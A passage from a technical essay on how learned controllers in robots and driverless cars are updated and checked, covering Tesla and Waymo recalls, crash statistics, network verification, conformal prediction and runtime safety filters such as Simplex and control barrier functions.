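Halfway between the two sets of weights in the example, the bus scores 0.65 and the lorry 0.475, so the car stops for the bus and passes the lorry, although the lorry's score is uncomfortably close to the threshold. This works because a linear model's scores also end up halfway. A deep network's scores may not, although it is more plausible that they will when both versions started from the same pretrained model.

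Other methods need more computing power. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, so an error made by only one of them has less effect. A system can also keep the old model alongside the new one and choose between their answers case by case. Both methods are difficult to run on a robot with a small computer and a fixed time for each decision, and someone still has to decide which model to trust when they disagree.

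The abstention paper uses a more cautious method, which leaves the answering model unchanged and adds only the option of giving no answer. A threshold is set to limit how many correct answers this withholds. For a car, declining to answer might mean waiting and asking a remote assistant. Such an update cannot make the model choose a new wrong answer, though it can make the car stop too often.

All of these methods need examples of the behaviour they are meant to protect, if only in a test set. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) uses a held-out set of examples to steer the collection of new training data towards likely flips. This resembles Tesla's practice of selecting recordings with triggers, and it too can miss problems that have never come up, because the validation set has no examples of them.

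### Forgetting a whole skill

If a robot is trained for long enough on only new material, the side effects can add up until it loses an earlier skill, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Each training step on the new task also changes the outputs for the old one, and without old examples in the data, training does not correct those changes.

Recent results for vision-language-action models differ on how serious forgetting is. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, from March 2026, reaches the conclusion in its title. Another paper from the same month, *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026), finds forgetting and attributes it to a gradual drift in how the model relates images, instructions and movements. After such drift, a robot might still recognise a cup and be able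 to grasp, but no longer connect "pick up the cup" with the right movement. The paper's method for limiting the drift outperformed earlier methods on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks.

Two months later, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) argued that existing evaluations systematically overestimate how well these models resist forgetting, and moved the tests from simulation to physical robots. Experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones, gave robust results across a range of manipulation tasks. So the optimistic view may be right for a developer who keeps the old data. Keeping it is easier on a company's servers than on a robot with limited storage, which is another reason to train centrally.

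An update can make a robot fail in situations it used to handle, even if its average success rate stays the same. If the robot succeeds at an old task in 90 per cent of runs both before and after the update, up to 10 per cent of the starting layouts may have gone from success to failure while the same number went from failure to success. The proposed ban on updates that worsen any protected safety skill would not block such an update if developers applied the ban to averages.

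### Tesla's rolling stops

Regulators' files contain several corrections to real vehicles, and in the easiest of them engineers had written the unwanted behaviour as a rule. From 20 October 2020, some Teslas running a test version of the company's driving software could roll through a junction with stop signs on every approach. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

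- The function was switched on in the car's settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility on the approach was sufficient.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The cars were behaving as the code specified, so no one had to trace a cause, and NHTSA's question was whether they should behave that way. Tesla discussed the function with the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable it in all 53,822 affected cars. Tesla knew of no collisions.

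The side effects of this correction were easy to foresee because the software already brought the car to a complete stop if any of the seven conditions failed. Disabling the function only extended this behaviour from most junctions to all of them, and Tesla did not need to write or train anything new.

Removing the rule that allowed rolling stops did not guarantee that the cars would always stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, on 25 January 2023 the agency raised concerns about the software's behaviour in four road environments and asked Tesla for another recall. That recall covered 362,758 vehicles, and Fortune (2023) reported that the examples of this behaviour again included not coming to a complete stop. A car can also fail to stop because it misses the sign or brakes too late, and deleting the rule fixes neither problem.

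Developers probably could not correct a rolling stop in the network that Tesla introduced in 2024 by deleting a line of code. If the network had learned the behaviour from recordings of human drivers, they would have to change the recordings or their weighting, retrain the network, and then check what else had changed.

### Tesla's withdrawn release

A network can misbehave even when its weights are not the problem, as happened with the faulty release that Tesla withdrew in October 2021. The release caused false warnings and sudden braking. Engineers who looked no further than the obvious suspect, the network that detects other vehicles, might have collected the false alarms and retrained it.

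NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes a different sequence of events. One of the car's two chips went into a low-power state when the car was parked in certain modes, such as Sentry Mode. When the car woke up, the new release could break communication between the chips. The video networks on the affected chip then ran less regularly than normal and could assign negative velocities to other vehicles. The emergency braking software, apparently working normally, reacted to these false velocities.

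Tesla's engineers found this within a day because they could reproduce it. By the evening of 24 October they had a sequence of events that produced the fault every time. They wrote a correction and ran the same sequence through the night, and the fault did not recur. This is much stronger evidence that the correction worked than a drop in complaints, which might have happened because fewer owners had parked in Sentry Mode. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related to the fault, and a December filing put the number of affected cars at 11,728, slightly above the first count.

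As emergency measures, Tesla reverted some cars to older software and switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars until the correction arrived. Switching these features off prevented false braking but left owners without that protection for about a day.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

The fault in Waymo's cars was harder to find because every component seemed to work correctly. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo explained the fault by comparing software versions. The features for yielding to priority vehicles were older than the August release, but they made cars drive off from stopped buses only after that release changed the prediction method.

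This is the lorry problem on a larger scale, whether or not the new prediction method was a trained network. An improvement in one part of the system altered the inputs to another part that no one had changed. A list of code that depends on the predictions would have included the yielding features, but also most of the planner.

The correction changed the car's priorities at a stopped bus. Waymo's filing also mentions other improvements around stopped buses, but not a change to the car's predictions. If the predictions are still wrong in the same way, they may affect other decisions that use them. A correction at the last step is quick to test, which matters when children are crossing, but it covers only the decision where someone noticed the fault.

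Incidents continued after the update, which suggests that the correction was incomplete. On 24 November, a week after the last car had received the new software, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and planned a recall. She cited 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News. Five more incidents in about seven weeks, which included two school holidays, are too few to establish a reliable trend. Education Week (2026) reported that districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo maintained that its updates had "meaningfully improved" the cars' behaviour, which could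 be true even though incidents continued.

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. In Austin on 12 January 2026, the remote assistant gave the Waymo car a wrong answer. The NTSB found that five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. The assistant answered just after the fourth passed. The NTSB has not said whether the passing vehicles influenced the answer. A rule that the car must see the stop arm fold in before it moves might have prevented this incident.

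Investigators would need to reconstruct every later incident in this way. Some may come from the original fault in situations the correction missed, some from other faults present from the start, and some from newer releases. All three look alike on a bus camera. Engineers can tell them apart by replaying each recording with the August, November and later versions and comparing what each computes, but only Waymo can do this. NHTSA started from a single media report, and in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) it set out to establish the scope of the problem and find similar incidents.

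Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, wrote that the recall had not fully fixed the problem, and expected the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after its investigation began in January 2026. The NTSB has since added another incident, from 25 March, in which a car passed a bus in Austin while children were boarding, according to Talk1370. NHTSA's inquiry of November 2026, which replaced its original evaluation, refers to "a large number of reported incidents". As Bot Mutiny points out, the total is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the correction removed.

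A second Waymo recall suggests that conflicts between priorities are a recurring source of faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why cars entered closed motorway construction zones at speed. The software either wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. These faults need different corrections, because reordering the priorities would not help a car that has not recognised the zone, and a car that has recognised it may still enter to avoid another hazard. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported in late November that Waymo had recorded 11 such entries and still had no final correction.

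## How far a learned controller's behaviour can be predicted before release

Waymo learned of its school-bus and construction-zone faults from cars already driving on public roads. To find such faults before release, engineers have to predict what a new version will do. They may want to know what the car will do in one exactly specified situation, how often it will fail over millions of miles, or whether it can ever do a particular thing, such as drive away from a stopped bus while children are crossing.

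If the weights are frozen, engineers can easily predict what a learned controller will do in one exact situation by running it on that input, as long as they also restore the software's memory and fix any random numbers. Rounding on parallel chips can vary slightly between runs, but this matters only when two scores are almost equal. However, the result covers only that input. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and practically none will match a test image pixel for pixel.

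### Counting miles

The most direct way to find out how often a car fails is to drive it and count. The formula for rare faults in a staged release applies to fatal crashes too, with $\lambda$ as their rate per mile and $n$ as the miles driven. To be 95 per cent confident that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company needs enough miles to make a clean record unlikely at the human rate:

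$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, used this method with the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time.

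Waymo's fleet is now much larger. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives a driverless total of just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. By the end of June the total was 271.3 million, so the cars were covering about 4 million miles a week. At 5 million a week, 275 million miles would take 55 weeks.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies in those 55 weeks and that the cars run the same software throughout. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a company would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 34 years at 5 million miles a week.

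A software version seldom stays in use that long. If one is used for three months, it covers 65 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage shows only that the death rate is below 4.6 per 100 million miles, a limit about four times the human rate. Most of those miles are also driven after the release, too late to help justify it.

Injuries are easier to measure because they are more common. Waymo's cars are involved in about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so 65 million miles would produce about 44 such crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30 per cent. That is precise enough to detect a version that doubled the number of injuries. Counting injury crashes would not have revealed the school-bus fault, because Waymo knew of no collisions from it.

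### Whether old miles count for new software

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. He told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that a bad release could make the cars dangerous overnight. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly accepts tests as evidence of reliability only if they used the same version of the software.

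A company that restarted its mileage count after every update, and updated its cars every few months, would never reach 275 million miles. But ignoring all earlier driving seems too pessimistic, since successive versions share most of their training data and design. Deciding how much the earlier miles should count is difficult because engineers cannot list everything that retraining has changed.

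Conservative Bayesian inference is one attempt to estimate how safe a new version is before release. As in other Bayesian methods, engineers start with a degree of confidence and update it as evidence comes in. For example, they might believe that the new version is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 2. If they are 90 per cent confident that it is good, 65 million miles without a death raise their confidence to 96 per cent. If they start at 50 per cent, the same evidence raises it only to 73 per cent. In practice, engineers can't narrow the possibilities to two rates. With the conservative method, they therefore supply only a few statements they can defend, consider every set of beliefs compatible with those statements, and report the least favourable result.

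*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to two failure rates, one before a change and one after, so that engineers can include what they know about how the two are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies it to software updates, retraining and moves to a new city, and finds that earlier driving can reduce how much new evidence is needed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a variant for staged release, in which a company drives little at first and expands as failure-free miles tighten the prediction for the next period.

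These methods make the assumptions explicit, but someone still has to supply the initial confidence. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, considers starting from some confidence more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's approach, because nobody puts a car on the road without precautions that already justify some, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. Some versions of the method also assume that an update is an improvement. Waymo presumably believed its August 2025 release was an improvement, and for most driving it may have been.

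### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most evidence on how a learned driving system performs without a human driver. The table covers 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to June 2026. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its figures for crashes avoided.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
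|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports for the same areas, excluding motorways, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. It doesn't do this for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

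Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance can't explain the gap. Even if the true average were nine crashes over that mileage, the reduction would still be about 85 per cent.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked an earlier part of the record for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. Companies must report far more minor contacts than human drivers do, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own result, though the study still relied on Waymo for the mileage.

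According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two studies counted different crashes in different years, and Waymo's weighting probably also contributes to the gap, since IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area.

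Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind at a rate 40 per cent lower than human drivers, and hit someone else from behind at a rate 91 per cent lower. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which could be a sign that the cars brake abruptly and other drivers run into them, but the lower rate of being hit from behind is evidence against this.

Injuries have fallen partly because driverless cars are often empty between trips, with no one inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined this effect in federal crash reports from all operators. Among the more severe crashes, 66 per cent of those involving human drivers injured someone, compared with 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars. The driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when a passenger was on board, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo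 replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction, though the injury percentage still somewhat overstates the improvement due to driving.

Henry Liu, who heads the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, told Zipper that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, and that he would like to see controlled experiments. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants companies to disclose how much remote staff contribute. The choice of human benchmark is also open to dispute, because the average driver includes people who are drunk or asleep. Impact NYC, for example, used New York's for-hire vehicles as its benchmark and claimed that Waymo's cars have more serious crashes per mile. Miller, who writes the newsletter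 *Changing Lanes*, says that claim is wrong.

The evidence on deaths is the weakest part of the record. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, although the company was not directly responsible for either. That rate is higher than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, but two crashes are too few to establish a difference, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The two figures also count different things. One of the Waymo crashes involved seven cars, and it would count once in national statistics but appear in the record of each car. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough to judge fatal crashes separately. Koopman told Zipper that a clear comparison would take around two billion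 miles, but more recently put the figure at one billion in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disputes Zipper's conclusion. The evidence supports The Argument on injuries, but Zipper is right that nobody knows yet about deaths. Even the injury rate is unknown for other companies, because they don't have to publish their mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for comparing their safety claims.

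Waymo's figures pool every software release. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for reliable statistics, and that recent versions account for most of the miles anyway. The pooled record is strong evidence that Waymo's process for approving releases has worked well on average, but weaker evidence about the next release, because the relevant sample size is the number of releases, however many miles were driven on each. If a company had released 20 versions and none had made injuries more common, the chance that the next one would do so could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

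### Proving something about a network

Unlike test driving, neural network verification can sometimes show that a network will never do a particular thing, because it treats the network as a formula and examines a whole range of inputs at once.

Suppose a tiny network calculates the size of a steering correction $y$, in degrees, from the car's distance $x$ to the right or left of the lane's centre, in metres:

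$$y = \text{relu}(x) + \text{relu}(-x)$$

Engineers want to prove that $y$ is never more than 1 when the car is within a metre of the centre. A quick method bounds each relu separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that $y$ is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. A verifier instead splits the range into two cases. If $x$ is zero or positive, the second relu is zero and $y = x$. If $x$ is negative, the first relu is zero and $y = -x$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, which proves the claim for every position in that range.

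Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Practical tools therefore use the quick bounds to rule out most cases and split only where necessary.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original version looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need about 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

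In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked required properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. They proved that the networks they tested had this property, and found an input for which one network violated a different property. No amount of flight testing could have proved the first result, and testers might never have found the violation.

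Proving what a collision-avoidance network will advise does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which also depends on how it turns and what the other aircraft does. Verifying a learned controller together with the machine's motion is harder. Yang, Dai and colleagues did this in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) for a pendulum and a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. They trained a second network to act as the Lyapunov function and proved that its value keeps decreasing from every starting state in a region.

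Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. By 2025, the problems collected for VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, involved networks ranging from ACAS Xu to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The smaller of the two networks that controlled Figure's humanoid had 80 million. But the properties to be verified are much narrower for larger networks. For a large image classifier, a typical property is only that slight changes to a few pixels of one stored photograph will not alter the answer.

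In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report on aircraft software, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) include formal proofs among the evidence that certification might require. They also want evidence about the network in the form that runs on the aircraft, because converting it to that form can change its outputs. They focus on networks that stop learning before they enter service, and do not specify how much evidence is enough.

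### Why nobody can prove "never hit a pedestrian"

For ACAS Xu, "an aircraft close ahead" can be defined by limits on five numbers. A camera image fed to a driving network consists of millions of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. No one can write down which combinations show a pedestrian, because people vary in size, clothing and posture, and may be half hidden behind a van. Engineers could train a second network to recognise pedestrians, but any proof would then cover only the pedestrians that network recognised.

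Whether a car will hit a pedestrian can't be read from the camera's pixels alone, because it depends on what happens over the next few seconds, including how well the tyres grip and what the pedestrian does. A proof that the car won't hit anyone would need a model of all this, and of how each of the car's movements changes the next image.

Engineers can instead prove robustness around a recorded image $x_0$:

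$$\text{if } |x_j - x_{0,j}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } j, \text{ the network gives the same answer}$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, this covers sensor noise or slightly brighter light, but not the same pedestrian standing half a metre to the left, because that changes many pixels by a large amount.

If a car produces a list of the objects around it, engineers can specify that the planned path must stay at least a metre from every pedestrian on the list, and try to prove this for the planning network alone. The proof would not cover pedestrians the cameras had missed.

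### What simulated miles can show

Waymo simulates thousands of miles for every mile its cars drive, so it could in principle complete 275 million miles in hours. But the results are only as accurate as the simulator. If it can reproduce the circumstances of 80 per cent of fatal crashes, unlimited simulated driving could bring the estimated rate for those crashes close to zero, but would provide no information about the other 20 per cent.

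Developers can test a simulator by recreating recorded drives with the same software version and comparing the simulated outcomes with the real ones. This checks the simulator in situations close to those the fleet has already met. Waymo describes its simulator as highly realistic, but its account of how the simulator works includes no measurements of how often simulated and real outcomes agree.

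Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but not about crashes that only a machine would have, because the police files contain none of those. Liu estimates that about 95 per cent of the situations in which driverless cars crash or hand over control are routine for a human driver.

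### Changing the lights, the camera and the words

Robot arms are easier to test systematically, because researchers can alter one thing at a time and repeat the task. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varied 14 features of 20 simulated tasks, including lighting, object colours and camera position. The success rates of five learned policies fell by 30 to 50 per cent, and by at least 75 per cent when several features changed together. Lighting, the colour of the target object and the number of other objects on the table mattered most.

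They then made similar changes around a real robot. The simulated results accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in the real ones ($R^2 = 0.61$). Developers can use a simulator of this quality to identify changes that are likely to cause trouble, but not to certify a failure rate of one in a million.

Newer vision-language-action models have similar weaknesses. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on the standard LIBERO tasks. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting posture reduced their success rate to below 30 per cent. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changed objects, positions, instructions and surroundings, and the success rate of models that had scored above 90 per cent on the original tasks fell to zero.

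Rewording the instructions made surprisingly little difference in *LIBERO-Plus*, and further tests showed that the models often ignored the instruction altogether. In *LIBERO-PRO*, robots made the same movements when the instruction was gibberish, and kept trying to grasp after someone had replaced the target object with an unrelated one. A model that has memorised "pick up the bowl" will pass any test that only rephrases the request, and may still pick up the bowl when told to leave it alone.

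These results come mostly from simulated tabletop tasks and from models trained on a small set of tasks, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a commercial car or humanoid. They do show that a success rate means little without a description of the test conditions, so a developer who reports 95 per cent should also report what happens when someone knocks the camera out of position.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

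If engineers can't test every condition, they might at least detect when a robot has left the conditions they tested. A common method uses the network's internal numbers. Let $z(x)$ be the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for the input $x$. The software measures how far this list is from the nearest one in the training data:

$$D(x) = \min_i \lVert z(x) - z(x_i) \rVert$$

If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the input counts as unfamiliar. Other methods train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ, or train a network to estimate how probable an input is.

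Setting the threshold is difficult. At ten checks a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary images raises six false alarms a minute. Reducing this to one an hour means flagging only one ordinary image in 36,000, and with a threshold that high the detector misses more of the unfamiliar images.

Some detectors also fail in unexpected ways. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained networks to estimate the probability of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks then assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had been trained on.

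Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could flag harmless situations and miss dangerous ones. A car with an unusual paint job is unfamiliar but harmless. Waymo's cars had encountered many school buses before the August release, so a detector probably would not have flagged them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a guaranteed margin around a network's predictions without requiring engineers to understand the network. Suppose it predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers take $n$ recorded cases that they did not use in training, measure the error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To cover a share $1-\alpha$ of new cases, they use the error at position

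$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 recordings and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, a circle of that radius around each prediction will contain the pedestrian at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds when the new case resembles the recorded ones, because its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking and so has a 90 per cent chance of being among the smallest 90.

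The guarantee holds for any network, however large, and engineers can recalculate the margin for a new version from the same recordings. But the guarantee is only an average over all cases. If running children are rare in the recordings, the circle could contain 95 per cent of adults but only half of those children, and still reach 90 per cent overall.

Predicting very rare failures takes a lot of data. Since $k$ cannot be larger than $n$, engineers need at least $1/\alpha - 1$ recordings, which is 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million. Successive images from a single drive don't count as separate recordings, because they are nearly identical.

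The proof also assumes that new cases resemble the recorded ones, so it fails under distribution shift. For example, a new version that passes closer to pedestrians may make them step back or hurry, and the errors measured with the old version then no longer apply. Some variants widen the margin when errors grow, but only after the first bad predictions.

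## Rules that check a learned controller while it runs

Engineers can't prove in advance that a large network will never command a dangerous movement, but they can try to block such a command before it reaches the brakes or motors. They do this with a runtime check, a separate and usually much simpler component that tests each action the network outputs and accepts, alters or replaces it. Because the check tests the network's actions rather than the network itself, it can stay the same when engineers update the network.

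*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with programs that sort lists. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. Then they check that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, they use the slow program. The final list is therefore always correct, even if the fast program has errors.

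There is often no way to tell whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha's solution is an easier test of whether a simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. If it could, the command goes through even if it is a poor choice, so the check can prevent some accidents but doesn't ensure that a car drives well.

### Switching to a backup

The best-known arrangement, Simplex, began as a way to install new software in factories without shutting them down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the usual safeguard of the time, in which several computers run copies of one program and the majority decides. Voting can't catch the program's mistakes, because every copy contains them. The copies are also hard to upgrade. If engineers upgrade a minority, the old version outvotes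 the new one, and if they upgrade the majority, a fault in the new version brings down the whole system.

Simplex instead combines an advanced controller, which performs the robot's task, with a simple backup and a monitor that switches control between them. The advanced controller can be a neural network. The backup doesn't have to perform the same task, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises. For example, a driverless taxi's backup needs to bring the car to a safe stop, but it doesn't need to be able to navigate to the passenger's destination.

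The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and the monitor runs ten times a second, the car moves a metre between checks, so the monitor must switch at least a metre before the last point where the backup could prevent an accident. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each machine. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the software repeatedly computes the region a car could reach in the near future. It switches to the backup if that region touches an obstacle or overlaps the region another car could reach.

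Aircraft use the same principle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and complex when Boeing introduced it. Its secondary controller used control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years by the time Sha wrote. Under the normal controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground, has an even simpler backup, a single predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

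In the original design, engineers must verify the backup beforehand and make sure that a fault in the advanced controller can't corrupt the backup or keep it from running on time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace verifying the backup in advance with checks during operation. The software allows an action only if it can find a complete safe plan for what comes after. If it can't, the machine follows the last plan that passed. This lets engineers use a backup that works well but is hard to verify, even another neural network. In simulated groups of F-16s, the method provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

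Classic Simplex also leaves the backup in control permanently once it has taken over, which would strand a taxi after its first close call. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for handing control back. The system also retrains the network during use on the situations that triggered the switch to the backup. This on-board learning produces untested weights, but the monitor reduces this danger because it still checks every action the network produces.

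### The smallest safe correction

A switch to the backup can be abrupt. Control barrier functions, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in view, allow a gentler intervention. Engineers choose a quantity $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The software then requires

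$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. If the network proposes an action $u_{\text{des}}$ that breaks this condition, the filter applies the nearest action $u$ that satisfies it:

$$\min_u\; (u - u_{\text{des}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Take a car that is moving at $v = 10$ m/s towards a stationary obstacle $d = 12$ metres ahead and can brake at $a = 5$ m/s². It needs 10 metres to stop, so a natural choice for $h$ is the distance left over:

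$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} = 12 - 10 = 2 \text{ m}$$

If $u$ is the car's acceleration, then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{v}{a}\,u = -10 - 2u$$

With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second, the condition is $-10 - 2u \ge -2$, which gives $u \le -4$ m/s². The filter would change a network output of $-1$ to $-4$ but leave an output of $-4.5$ unchanged.

The required braking rises smoothly as $h$ falls. At this speed, the filter would have accepted $-1$ at 18 metres, and it requires the full $-5$ only when $h$ reaches zero. A Simplex monitor that switched at the last possible moment would let the network brake at $-1$ for another quarter of a second and then brake fully. Raising $\alpha$ moves the filter closer to that behaviour. With $\alpha = 2$, the limit at 12 metres is $-3$.

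This filter needs very little computation, but finding a suitable $h$ for a complicated robot is difficult. Schoellig and colleagues describe an alternative, the predictive safety filter, which plans a short way ahead at every step. It accepts an action if the robot could still reach one of a small set of states that engineers know are safe, such as standing still, after taking it. The engineers don't have to describe every safe state, but the robot's computer has to solve a larger problem at each step.

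A filter can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose a pillar stands exactly between a robot and its goal, and the network keeps outputting a command to go straight ahead. The smallest safe change is to cancel the forward movement, and nothing in the formula makes the robot go around the pillar. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) is about resting points like this, which a robot may return to even after a small push.

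### When the measured distance is wrong

The proof that $h$ stays positive relies on the robot having the correct value of $d$. Suppose the sensor in the braking example reports 12 metres when the true gap is 9. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable, yet the filter computes $h = 2$ and treats the state as safe.

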